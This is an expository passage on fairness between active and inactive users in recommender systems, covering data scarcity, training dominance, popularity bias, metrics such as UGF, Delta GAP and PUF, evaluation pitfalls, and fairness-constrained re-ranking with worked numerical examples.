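Suppose 60% of the films a user enjoys are dramas, and her record is a random sample of the films she enjoys. If the record has five films, there is a 32% chance that fewer than half are dramas, which would wrongly suggest that she mostly enjoys other genres. With fifty films, the chance is 6%. The standard error of the estimated share of dramas falls from 0.22 to 0.07, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of films.

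A user vector is harder to estimate than one percentage. Five choices are too few to determine the 64 entries in one of Li and colleagues' vectors. The randomly drawn unseen items and the penalty on large entries determine the rest, and neither provides much information about the user.

Short records are also more sensitive to noise. One gift bought for somebody else makes up 20% of a record of five purchases but only 2% of a record of fifty. *Proactive Dimension-Adaptive Denoising for Graph Collaborative Filtering via Representation Coherence* (2026) tested a method for suppressing such noise on MovieLens-1M, with users split into five equal groups by activity. Recall in the top five rose over the baseline by 15.90% for the least active group and 7.60% for the most active, as expected if noise does more harm in short records.

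*Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) removed 15 ratings from each user's training data, and accuracy fell for every model tested. Removing the latest 15 generally reduced accuracy more than removing the first 15, especially for models that use the order of the ratings. But the deletion also left less data about the films, so some of the loss may come from poorer item vectors.

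The usual datasets leave out the least active users. In the four Amazon datasets that Fu and colleagues used, every user had at least four purchases in the training data, and about 7,100 of the roughly 22,300 beauty customers had exactly four. The many real customers who have bought only one or two things don't appear.

### Dominance

A user with *d* interactions in a catalogue of *m* items contributes *d*(*m* − *d*) triples to the BPR loss. In the beauty catalogue of 12,101 items, a user with fifty interactions contributes 602,550 triples and a user with five contributes 60,480, so the first has about ten times the weight of the second. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* to show that the original BPR loss favours heavy users.

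The effect on any one item is smaller than this ratio suggests. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) explains that each user who has chosen an item pulls the item's vector towards their own. If three heavy users and seven light users have watched a film, seven of the ten pulls come from light users, however many other films the heavy users have watched. Heavy users gain their influence by pulling on the vectors of many films, and by pushing away more of the films they haven't watched.

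*Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani, Dehghan and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of interactions from the most active 5% of users and from everyone else in eight datasets. The counts add up to 70% of each dataset, which is probably the training portion. The shares and averages below are calculated from these counts.

| Dataset | Share of interactions from the top 5% of users | Average per active user | Average per inactive user |
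|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 18.3% | 270 | 63 |
| Epinions (opinions) | 16.9% | 91 | 24 |
| Amazon toys | 16.8% | 36 | 9 |
| Amazon office products | 15.3% | 32 | 9 |
| Gowalla (places) | 13.9% | 115 | 37 |
| BookCrossing (books) | 12.7% | 32 | 12 |
| Foursquare (places) | 9.7% | 37 | 18 |
| Last.fm (music) | 5.6% | 27 | 24 |

The active group, the top 5% of users, accounts for 12,220 of 72,496 interactions in Epinions and 12,698 of 69,500 in MovieLens. The other 95% supply more than four fifths of the data in every dataset, so active users don't dominate in the sense of outweighing everyone else combined. The two groups barely differ on Last.fm, where the average "active" user has only three more interactions than the average "inactive" one.

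Liu and colleagues split users at the median instead of using the 5% rule, and the more active half held 80% of the interactions on Gowalla, 75% on Yelp and 78% on Amazon books. Many of the users whom the 5% rule calls inactive are therefore fairly active, and the less active half supplies 20% to 25% of the data.

Active users can supply a large share of the training data without harming inactive users if both groups want the same things. Both groups' data then move the model in the same direction, and the active users' data improve the item vectors for everybody. Active users dominate only if the groups' preferences conflict and their shares of the data are unequal. Researchers can check for a conflict by comparing the groups' gradients. A group's gradient is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way.

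Suppose a model has two parameters, the active users' gradient is (1, 0.2) and the inactive users' gradient is (−0.3, 0.4). Their inner product is −0.22, so a small step using only one group's gradient raises the other group's loss. Measured in multiples of the step size, a step using only the inactive users' gradient would lower their loss by about 0.25. A step using the sum of the two gradients lowers it by only about 0.03, while lowering the active users' loss by about 0.82.

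Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Memory for Generative Recommendation*, retrained TIGER, a generative recommender, on successive periods of Amazon purchases. They sorted users into five groups by history length and found that, in the parameters all users share, the gradients of the two most active groups conflicted with those of the other three. The conflict disappeared when they added a memory layer in which each user's history activates only a few slots, so that different kinds of behaviour mostly update different parameters.

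It is less clear whether the conflict hurts inactive users. After the first retraining on toy purchases, accuracy rose for active users and fell for inactive ones. Over the four test periods, though, TIGER's recall in the top ten fell by half for active toy buyers, from 0.0505 to 0.0251, and by about a quarter for inactive ones, from 0.0903 to 0.0672. Inactive users did worse over time for video games and CDs. Each period has its own test purchases, so some of these changes may have occurred only because a period was harder to predict.

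The inactive users also had higher recall in all of these comparisons, contrary to the usual pattern, possibly because TIGER uses at most a user's ten latest interactions. This limit removes much of the advantage of a long record.

### Less varied paths to items

Fu and colleagues give a more specific account for recommenders that use a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which every link has a type, such as "bought" or "has the brand". The recommender looks for paths from a user to a product and shows the path as the explanation. In their example, it might suggest a bracelet to a customer called Luna because somebody who bought the same key chain also bought the bracelet, or a sweater because it shares a brand with an earlier purchase. A path's pattern is its sequence of link types, without the particular people and products.

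To measure how varied a user's paths are, Fu and colleagues borrow Simpson's index of diversity from ecology. If a user has *N* paths, of which $n_i$ follow pattern *i*, the index is

$$1-\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

A user's score is the probability that two of their paths picked at random follow different patterns. Fu and colleagues describe it as the probability that the patterns match, but their formula gives the probability that they differ. A user with ten paths split 8, 1 and 1 among three patterns scores 1 − 56/90 = 0.38. With a split of 4, 3 and 3, the score is 1 − 24/90 = 0.73.

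On the Amazon data, the 95% of users with the fewest purchases had lower scores than the top 5%. Fu and colleagues argue that these users get worse recommendations because the recommenders sample paths to fit the overall distribution of patterns, which is highly skewed.

Their account combines scarcity and dominance. The sampling step is a form of dominance because the most common patterns crowd out the rest. Scarcity could explain the low variety, but having fewer paths is not enough on its own. If every user's paths were independent draws from the same mixture of patterns, the index would have the same average for users with five paths as for users with five hundred. Real paths are not independent because a single purchase can produce dozens of the same kind, which could be why users with few purchases score low.

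Inactive users may also have narrower interests. *Behavior patterns of online users and the effect on information filtering* (2011) found that the items chosen by users with few choices are more alike than those chosen by active users. This ought to make inactive users easier to predict, so low variety need not mean low accuracy.

Fu and colleagues observed both lower variety and lower accuracy for inactive users, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Their re-ranking method, which favours patterns that are rare in the training data, raised inactive users' accuracy. It also imposed fairness constraints, so the gain can't be credited to variety alone.

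### Experiments that separate scarcity from dominance

Giving every user the same total weight removes the imbalance in the loss without adding any information, so it tests more directly whether active users dominate training. Liu and colleagues trained models with the number of triples drawn for each user proportional to the user's activity, as in the original BPR loss, and also with the same number for every user, as LightGCN normally does. With 25 triples per user, each interaction of a user who has five is drawn about five times per pass over the data, while each interaction of a user who has a hundred is drawn about once every four passes.

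The table gives recall in the top 20, averaged over all users.

| Model and data | Equal weight per user | Weight by activity |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.0976 | 0.0910 |
| Matrix factorisation, Yelp | 0.0276 | 0.0277 |
| Matrix factorisation, Amazon books | 0.0039 | 0.0044 |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.1805 | 0.1766 |
| LightGCN, Yelp | 0.0620 | 0.0629 |
| LightGCN, Amazon books | 0.0349 | 0.0351 |

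Equal weights performed clearly better only on Gowalla, and two of the other differences are tiny. When Liu and colleagues tuned the weighting, the best setting ranged from fully equal to fully proportional, depending on the model and the data. The results are averages that count every user once, so large gains for the less active half would have raised them unless the active half lost about as much. Liu and colleagues don't split the results by activity, so such an offsetting loss remains possible.

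Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs*, trained two versions of LightGCN on the same examples. One had no user weights, and the other gave a user with *n* recorded items the weight 1/log(*an* + 1). With *a* = 0.1, each interaction of a user with five items counts 4.4 times as much as each interaction of a user with fifty. The user with fifty items then has 2.3 times the total influence of the user with five, compared with ten times without weights.

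For the 1,000 least active users, the weights raised recall in the top 20 from 42.18% to 42.97% on MovieLens, from 48.60% to 50.60% on Pinterest and from 11.97% to 12.62% on Epinions. Everyone else's scores also rose, by 1% to 3% of their previous values. So active users' dominance seems to hurt inactive users, but not very much, and reducing it doesn't have to hurt the others. Very strong weights made overall results worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a few inactive users dominating the training instead. Scarce data would have the same effect, since those weights give the most emphasis to the least reliable records.

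In the same paper, adding data raised recall more than weighting users did, though the comparison is rough. Before applying user weights, Wu and colleagues add to each user's record items predicted from the largest patterns in the interaction matrix, and they repeat the choices that these patterns also predict. On MovieLens, this raised overall recall from 26.68% to 38.40%, and the user weights then raised it to 39.56%. On Epinions, recall rose from 10.93% to 12.62% and then to 13.01%. The gain from adding data calls for some caution because the researchers removed test interactions from the added examples, so the test set influenced training. The comparison with and without user weights is safer, since both versions share this flaw.

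Liu and colleagues tested dominance another way. They divided users into four groups, by whether their activity was above or below the median and whether the items they chose were more or less popular than the median user's. They then trained LightGCN on a random 20% of all users, trained it again with extra users from one of the four groups, and measured how much recall changed for the original 20%.

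Adding active users with a taste for unpopular items raised overall recall more than adding any other group on all three datasets, and it raised recall by up to 10% for users who prefer unpopular items. Adding light users with popular tastes often helped least. Much of the difference comes from the quantity of data, because the experiment added equal numbers of users, and each active user with unpopular tastes contributed three to four times as many interactions as a light user. Active users with popular tastes contributed nearly as many but were less useful, so variety seems to matter too.

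*Uncovering the information core in recommender systems* (2014) similarly found that a core of key users is enough to produce satisfactory recommendations. These results fit poorly with the idea that heavy users mainly crowd others out. The most direct test would be to train a model without the heaviest users and evaluate it only on inactive users, but none of the experiments does this.

Other training choices can favour active users even when the weights are equal. *Evaluating and Addressing Fairness Across User Groups in Negative Sampling* (2023) compared each item a user had chosen with items they had not, and raised the number of unchosen items in steps from 1 to 16 for four groups of users. Recommendations for the most active group always improved and were best at 16, while those for inactive users often improved little or got worse. A plausible reason is that heavy users may well dislike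 the items they have not chosen, whereas inactive users have probably never seen them, so extra comparisons lead the model to make more mistakes about inactive users.

### Activity and the taste for popular items

Active users may also differ from inactive ones in what they like. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019) examined this on MovieLens-1M, counting the 20% of films with the most ratings as popular. The more films a user had rated, the smaller the share of those films that were popular. The researchers' explanation is that there are only so many popular films, and heavy users run out of them.

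Only the heaviest users run out of popular films and have to rate less popular ones. The top 20% of 3,706 films is 741 films, so someone with 1,000 ratings must have rated at least 259 films outside that group. The average user has 166 ratings and could have rated only popular films. It is more likely that people first see the popular films that appeal to them and then move on to less popular ones.

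Abdollahpouri and colleagues then took the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films in their records, whom they call niche users, and the fifth with the largest share. More than half of the films that niche users had rated were outside the popular set. Niche users also had the longest records, while the fifth with the most popular tastes had the shortest. Every real recommender they tested gave all groups a larger share of popular films than their records contained, and the mismatch was largest for niche users. So on MovieLens, popularity bias distorts the recommendations of active users most, even though researchers usually find that inactive users get less accurate recommendations.

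If active users choose more of the unpopular films, they make up a larger share of those films' viewers than of viewers overall. The 18% in the table above then understates how much the vectors for unpopular films depend on active users' tastes.

Researchers have repeated the analysis in other fields, including music in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (2019). *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems* (2022) found that the items in longer records were less popular on average in all four datasets, which include films, books and anime. The pattern differed somewhat in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), where readers with mixed tastes had the longest records, followed by niche readers and then readers of bestsellers.

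The link between a user's activity and the popularity of their items almost disappears when the items are places to visit. *The Unfairness of Active Users and Popularity Bias in Point-of-Interest Recommendation* (2022) reports correlations of −0.082 on Gowalla and −0.0785 on Yelp between the length of a user's record and the average popularity of the places in it, so activity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in popularity. Geography is a likely reason. People can watch any film in the catalogue, but they visit places near home or on their travels, which may or may not be popular across the whole dataset.

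In Liu and colleagues' four user groups, the link between activity and taste also varies by dataset. On Gowalla, light users with unpopular tastes made up 27.2% of all users, and active users with unpopular tastes made up 22.8%. On Yelp the two groups were almost equal in size, and on Amazon books the active group was larger, at 26.3% against 23.7%.

Liu and colleagues compared these figures with shuffled data, in which they randomly swapped interactions between users while keeping every user's activity and every item's popularity the same. On all three datasets, the real data had more active users with unpopular tastes than the shuffled data, by over two standard deviations. Active users run out of popular items in the shuffled data too, so the excess must come from something else, such as a difference in taste.

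Light users' taste for popular items is harder to measure, because one or two very popular items can largely determine the average popularity of a short record. On Gowalla, light users with popular tastes chose items 74.7% more popular than the average user's, compared with 38.4% for active users with popular tastes. Some of that difference may be due to chance, and a user whose record looks mainstream after five visits may look quite different after fifty.

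## How the gap between active and inactive users is measured

Studies of inactive users usually reduce the difference in service to one number. Li and colleagues start from a condition they call user-oriented group fairness, or UGF, under which both groups get the same average recommendation quality. Real systems don't meet it exactly, so Li and colleagues measure how far a system falls short:

$$\mathrm{UGF}(Z_1,Z_2,W)=\left|\frac{1}{|Z_1|}\sum_{i\in Z_1}M(W_i)-\frac{1}{|Z_2|}\sum_{i\in Z_2}M(W_i)\right|$$

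User-oriented group fairness (UGF) is the difference between the average accuracy of recommendations for active users and for inactive users, using a score such as F1@10 or NDCG@10. A recommender is ε-fair if its UGF is at most ε. If active users average 0.30 and inactive users 0.12, UGF is 0.18, so the recommender is ε-fair for ε = 0.2 but not for ε = 0.1.

The name is confusing because a higher UGF means a less fair system. UGF is the absolute difference between the two groups' average scores, so it doesn't show which group gets better recommendations or how good they are. Averages of 0.12 for active users and 0.30 for inactive users give a UGF of 0.18, the same as if the averages were swapped. A recommender that scores zero for every user has a UGF of zero, the fairest possible value.

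Later papers have made the naming more confusing. *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the name UOF for the same difference, and notes that equal performance across activity levels is usually impossible in practice. *Leave No One Behind* (2025) keeps Li and colleagues' name and formula but compares users who also have a record on a second service with users who don't.

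Zhang, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, use UGF to mean nearly the opposite. They sort users into ordered groups by estimated contribution to training, which combines the length of a user's record with two measures of how that record behaves early in training. Their UGF is the rank correlation between the groups' contribution and accuracy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If there were two groups, formed by record length alone, with average scores of 0.36 for active users and 0.13 for inactive ones, the recommender would get a perfect 1 on their scale and a poor 0.23 on Li and colleagues'.

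### Who counts as active

Li and colleagues rank users in the training data by number of interactions, by total spending, and by the highest price paid for a single item, and treat the top 5% of each ranking as the advantaged group. The price ranking is the weakest sign of activity, since one expensive purchase can put a customer in the top group.

Rahmani and colleagues use the same 5% rule for interactions and also group users by popular items. They call an item popular if it is among the 20% with the most interactions, and their advantaged group is the 20% of users who interacted with the largest number of popular items. Because they use the number of popular items rather than the share of a user's record, this mostly selects users with long records. On MovieLens, the advantaged group averages 185 interactions per user and the others average 46. Abdollahpouri and colleagues rank users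 by share, which puts those with short records at the top, so two similar-sounding groupings can select nearly opposite sets of users.

Rahmani and colleagues' figures for Last.fm also look inconsistent. The top 20% of users by popular items average 33 interactions each, but the top 5% by interactions average only 27. If both groupings counted the same interactions, the top 5% would average at least as many as any larger group. The researchers may have ranked Last.fm users by something else, such as the number of plays. If so, a small accuracy gap between active and inactive users on Last.fm wouldn't show that activity is unimportant there.

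### The gaps before any correction

The table shows Li and colleagues' results on Amazon grocery purchases for NeuMF, a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. Scores are percentages, calculated before any correction of the lists for fairness.

| Users grouped by | F1@10, active | F1@10, inactive | UGF | NDCG@10, active | NDCG@10, inactive | UGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
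| Number of interactions | 36.02 | 12.51 | 23.51 | 68.34 | 36.13 | 32.21 |
| Total spending | 33.16 | 12.82 | 20.34 | 64.02 | 36.59 | 27.43 |
| Highest price paid | 22.84 | 13.98 | 8.86 | 51.48 | 38.07 | 13.41 |

The gap is much smaller when users are grouped by the highest price they paid, as one would expect if that ranking is a weaker indicator of activity.

With users grouped by number of interactions, the active group's F1@10 was 2.2 to 3.1 times the inactive group's across all four models and all three datasets that Li and colleagues tested. The ratio for NDCG@10 was lower, at 1.5 to 2.0.

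### How much of the gap is arithmetic

The difference between those two ratios comes partly from the way F1@10 works. If a user has *h* hidden items and the list contains *H* of them, the formula simplifies to

$$F1@10=\frac{2H}{10+h}$$

The highest possible score is 0.18 for a user with one hidden item and 0.67 for a user with five. Users in Amazon Beauty average about nine interactions, and Li and colleagues hold out a tenth of interactions for the final test. Many inactive users therefore have about one hidden item and can score no higher than about 0.18.

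The following calculations are not in Li and colleagues' paper. Suppose a recommender treats all users alike. Each hidden item has a 40% chance of ranking above every item the user didn't choose, and otherwise it doesn't appear on the list.

| Hidden items | Best possible F1@10 | Average F1@10 | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
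| 5 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Users with five hidden items score 3.7 times as high on F1@10 as users with one, even when the recommender is equally good at finding each item. NDCG@10 is much less sensitive to the number of hidden items, but still depends on it. Higher places in the list earn more credit, so finding two of five items and ranking them first and second earns 55% of the maximum score rather than 40%.

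Applying this to the grocery data requires the number of hidden items in each group. Li and colleagues don't report it, but their other figures give a rough range. At least 2.75% of users have 30 or more interactions in the training data, and 6.44% have 20 or more, so the top 5% must average at least 25.5 training interactions. Since the test set is an eighth the size of the training set, they must average at least 3.2 hidden items.

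The overall averages help estimate how many hidden items each inactive user has. NeuMF's overall F1@10 of 14.51% is consistent with active users making up 8.5% of the users tested, rather than 5%. The likely reason is that holding out a random tenth leaves about two fifths of all users, nearly all of them inactive, with no hidden items and therefore no score. Dividing the remaining hidden items among the inactive users who do get a score gives at most about 1.6 each.

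Active users have an average of 3.2 hidden items and inactive users have 1.6, so a recommender that found the same share of each group's items would still give active users an F1@10 about 1.8 times as high. This difference in hidden items accounts for roughly 40% of the 23.51-point gap, and it would account for nearly 90% if most inactive users had only one hidden item. Even a perfect recommender would have a UGF of about 0.2 on these data when the score is F1@10, not far below NeuMF's 0.235. A constraint that forced UGF well below 0.2 would therefore prevent a recommender from giving every user a perfect list.

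Active users seem to get better recommendations on these datasets. Their NDCG@10 is 1.5 to 2.0 times that of inactive users, and the arithmetic of the metric would account for a factor of only perhaps 1.1 to 1.3. But F1@10, which Li and colleagues use in their fairness constraint, overstates the difference.

### Ranking against a hundred items

NDCG@10 has a separate problem in this experiment because the hidden items are ranked against a sample of only 100. If the model ranks an active user's hidden item 50th in the full Beauty catalogue of 12,101 items and an inactive user's 500th, both users score zero against the full catalogue because neither item is in the top ten. Among 100 sampled items, on average only 0.4 would rank above the active user's item and about four above the inactive user's. The expected NDCG@10 is then 0.87 for the active user and 0.41 for the inactive one. A large part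 of a published gap could therefore come from items that neither group would be shown.

Sampling can change which of two models looks better, so it could also hide or reverse a gap between two groups of users. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* compares two models on the Coveo dataset. One had 8.1% higher recall in the top 20 than the other when the hidden items were ranked against the full catalogue, but 4.7% lower recall when they were ranked against 100 sampled items. The effect of sampling depends only on where the hidden items fall in the full ranking.

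Some researchers estimate the full-catalogue score from the sampled ranks. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) propose such an estimator in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* and point out a "blind spot" in basic item sampling. The error in the estimated score can still be substantial for short lists, which research on inactive users nearly always uses.

### Users who never appear

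The Amazon datasets are "5-core", meaning that every user and item has at least five interactions, so they leave out the least active customers. McAuley Lab's *Recommender Systems Datasets* lists 82.83 million reviews by 20.98 million people in the full collection. That is about four reviews per person across all product categories, so the average customer would fail the filter even before the data were split by category.

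In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) examined 517 papers published between 2001 and 2024 and found that researchers commonly prepare their data with a narrow set of steps, particularly dropping users or items with too few interactions.

In the bachelor's thesis *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, Winter (2025) measured what such filters remove. The table shows the effect of dropping users with fewer than five interactions.

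| Dataset | Users before | Users after | Users kept | Interactions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 104,439 | 77,873 | 75% | 98% |
| MovieLens | 268,342 | 132,958 | 50% | 91% |
| Amazon toys | 406,436 | 101,882 | 25% | 83% |
| Yelp | 949,214 | 129,820 | 14% | 58% |

These losses result partly from the method. Winter first cut each dataset to three million randomly chosen interactions, which shortened users' records. The average number of interactions per user fell from 102 to 11 in MovieLens but only from 4.0 to 3.2 in Yelp, so the Yelp row is the best guide to a real service.

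After the filter, the average Yelp user has 13 interactions. A study that splits these users into the top 5% and everyone else compares very heavy users with moderately active ones. It leaves out people with one or two visits, who are the majority on Yelp, so the true gap could well be larger than the measured one.

Filtering can also make recommenders look better. Winter found that traditional algorithms such as matrix factorisation had a higher NDCG@10 when both the training and test data were filtered, but this advantage largely disappeared on unfiltered test data. The more users Winter removed from the training data, the worse all the algorithms did on the unfiltered test data.

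### Delta GAP

UGF compares accuracy. To measure whether a group gets more popular items than its history warrants, Abdollahpouri and colleagues introduced group average popularity, or GAP, and its relative change, Delta GAP:

$$\mathrm{GAP}(g)=\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{u\in g}\frac{1}{|p_u|}\sum_{i\in p_u}\phi(i),\qquad \Delta\mathrm{GAP}(g)=\frac{\mathrm{GAP}_r(g)-\mathrm{GAP}_p(g)}{\mathrm{GAP}_p(g)}$$

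Here φ(*i*) is the share of all users who have rated item *i*. In $\mathrm{GAP}_p$, $p_u$ is the set of items in the user's history, and $\mathrm{GAP}_r$ is the same average over the items the system recommends. A Delta GAP of zero means the recommendations are as popular, on average, as the items in the group's histories, and a positive value means they are more popular. *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020) calls the same quantity popularity lift.

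In the film service from the beginning, Ann is the active user and the other three are the inactive group. Film 1 has a popularity of 0.75, Films 2 and 3 have 0.5, and Films 4 and 5 have 0.25. The films Ben has watched average 0.625, and Cara's and Dan's each average 0.5, so the group's GAP is 0.54. If the service recommends to each user one of the most popular films they haven't seen, Ben gets Film 3, Cara gets Film 2 and Dan gets Film 1. These average 0.58, so the group's Delta GAP is +0.08. Ann has only Film 5 left. Her history averages 0.5 and her recommendation has a popularity of 0.25, so her Delta GAP is −0.5, even though the service used the same rule for everyone.

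Real catalogues are much larger, and few users run out of popular items so completely. A more important quirk is that Delta GAP divides by the average popularity of the group's history. If the service recommends items with an average popularity of 0.30 to two groups whose histories average 0.10 and 0.25, Delta GAP is +2.0 for the first group and +0.2 for the second. Abdollahpouri and colleagues found the largest Delta GAP among niche users for every algorithm, partly because those users have a smaller denominator. They also found that a most-popular list had the highest Delta GAP, followed by ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has rated, while random recommendations had a negative one.

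Like the film study, *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* found that the users with the least interest in popular items got worse recommendations. But GAP did not give the same results for music as it had for films. The researchers think this is probably because there were many more items.

Delta GAP is also convenient because it needs no relevance labels, but it therefore doesn't measure whether users want the recommended items. A list can match the average popularity of a user's history exactly and contain nothing the user wants. Because Delta GAP uses group averages, users who get items that are too popular can also cancel out users who get items that are too obscure.

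### Measures that need no groups

Splitting users into two groups hides the differences within each group. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) applied the same measures to groups and to individuals, including the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score and close to 1 when one person has everything. They tested language models as recommenders and grouped users by attributes such as gender and age, not by activity. For GLM-4-9B on MovieLens-1M, the Gini index of NDCG@10 was 0.13 between groups and 0.71 between individuals.

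The 62.3% of users with no relevant item in their list scored zero, which alone puts the Gini index across individual users at 0.62 or higher. When users have few hidden items, a measure of individual inequality mostly reflects who happened to get a relevant item in their list.

The standard deviation of users' accuracy scores is another common measure. Like the Gini index, it takes no account of which users get the bad lists. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, argue that this misses the usual meaning of individual fairness, which is that similar people should get similar treatment. Their measure, Pairwise User unFairness or PUF, weights the difference in accuracy between two users by how similar the users are:

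$$\mathrm{PUF}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{\{u,u'\}}\mathrm{sim}(u,u')\,\lvert S(u)-S(u')\rvert$$

Here *m* is the number of users, *S* is an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and the sum counts each pair of users once. The formula printed in the paper counts each pair twice, which would let PUF exceed the stated maximum of 1. Similarity also ranges from 0 to 1 and is calculated from the overlap between the two users' training records.

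Suppose four users have accuracy scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The standard deviation is 0.3 regardless of which users are similar to each other, but PUF changes. If the two well-served users have a similarity of 0.9, the two badly served users also have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1, PUF is 0.04. If instead each well-served user has a similarity of 0.9 to a different badly served user, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1, PUF is 0.20. The second case looks much more like unfair treatment, because the system serves one user well and another with similar taste badly.

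Rampisela and colleagues tested the measures on four datasets and seven recommenders. In one experiment, they gave every user a list of relevant items, then replaced these with irrelevant items for 10% of users at a time. Inequality should be highest when about half the users have good lists and disappear when everyone's list is equally bad. PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern, while the Gini index kept rising as accuracy fell. In another experiment, they artificially varied how similar users were to each other. When nearly all users were dissimilar, PUF was close to zero while the standard deviation of NDCG@10 stayed at about 0.2.

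They take this as evidence that the standard deviation can make a system look less fair than it is, but it can also be read as a weakness of PUF. On QK-video, a sparse dataset of shared videos, all seven recommenders had a PUF of 0.0003 or less, so their scores were hard to distinguish. PUF and the standard deviation ranked the recommenders similarly but not identically, and on most of the datasets the PUF ranking was almost the reverse of the accuracy ranking. A recommender that does badly for everyone leaves little room for differences between users, so a low PUF, like a low UGF, means little without accuracy scores.

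PUF is also poorly suited to comparing active and inactive users, because pairs with very different record lengths tend to get low weights. Rampisela and colleagues base the weights on either the Jaccard index or cosine similarity. The Jaccard index divides the number of items two users share by the number that appear in at least one of their records. If one user has five items and another has fifty, the Jaccard index is at most 0.1 and cosine similarity at most 0.32, even if the longer record includes all five items from the shorter one. Rescaling the similarities within each dataset, as Rampisela and colleagues do, doesn't remove this tendency. They argue that someone with only a few past interactions is a different kind of user, whose recommendations need not be as accurate as those for a user with a long record.

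## Re-ranking recommendations under a fairness constraint

Li and colleagues narrow the gap between active and inactive users without retraining the base model. They choose all users' final lists together to maximize the total base-model score while keeping UGF within a fixed limit. Fu and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, had earlier built a more elaborate version for recommenders that explain their suggestions.

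### The optimisation problem

For each of *n* users, the base model supplies *N* candidate items and a score $S_{ij}$ for each of them. Re-ranking fills in a table *W* with a row for every user and a column for every place in the candidate list. The entry $W_{ij}$ is 1 if user *i*'s final list includes candidate *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to find the table that solves

$$\max_{W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}S_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{UGF}(Z_1,Z_2,W)\le\varepsilon,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{N}W_{ij}=K,\quad W_{ij}\in\{0,1\}$$

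The sum is the total base-model score of everything the service recommends. The conditions say that UGF can't exceed ε, that every user gets exactly *K* items, and that an item is either in a list or out of it. Once the solver has picked the *K* items, their original scores decide the order in which the user sees them. (The paper prints the limit on UGF as a strict inequality, but its definition of ε-fairness allows equality and its experiments include ε = 0.)

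Without the limit on UGF, each user would get the *K* candidates with the highest scores. With the limit, whether one user's list has to change depends on how accurate the other users' lists are, because UGF compares group averages.

With F1@10 as the accuracy measure, the limit takes a simple form. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if candidate *j* is one of user *i*'s hidden items and 0 if it isn't, and let $h_i$ be the number of hidden items the user has. Then

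$$F1@10_i=\frac{2}{10+h_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_{ij}W_{ij}$$

Li and colleagues use F1@10 in the constraint throughout. Under this metric, each relevant item in a user's list adds a fixed amount to the user's score, and every other item adds nothing. The group averages are therefore weighted sums of the entries in *W*, and the limit on their difference becomes two linear inequalities, one for each sign of the difference. NDCG@10 can't be written as a weighted sum of this kind, because an item's credit depends on how many higher-scoring items are in the same list.

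A problem with a linear objective, linear conditions and variables that must be 0 or 1 is a 0-1 integer programme. Such problems are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A user with 101 candidates and ten places has about 19 trillion possible lists, and the beauty data have 22,363 users. Li and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial solver, and rely on fast heuristics that find good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Later methods try to reduce the computation.

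### An example with three users

Suppose each list has one item, and a user's accuracy is 1 if that item is relevant (a hit) and 0 if it isn't (a miss). User A is active, and users B and C are inactive. Each user has two candidate items.

| User | Group | Score of the relevant item | Score of the irrelevant item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | active | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | inactive | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | inactive | 0.4 | 0.7 |

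The base model recommends each user's highest-scoring candidate, which gives A a hit and the other two users misses. The active group's average is 1 and the inactive group's is 0, so UGF, the difference between them, is 1. With two candidates for each of the three users, there are eight possible sets of lists.

| A | B | C | Active average | Inactive average | UGF | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
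| hit | miss | miss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| hit | hit | miss | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| miss | miss | miss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| hit | miss | hit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| miss | hit | miss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| hit | hit | hit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| miss | miss | hit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| miss | hit | hit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |

If ε is 0.5, the best allowed solution corrects B's list and leaves the others unchanged. This lowers the total score by 0.1 and raises the number of users who get a relevant item from one to two.

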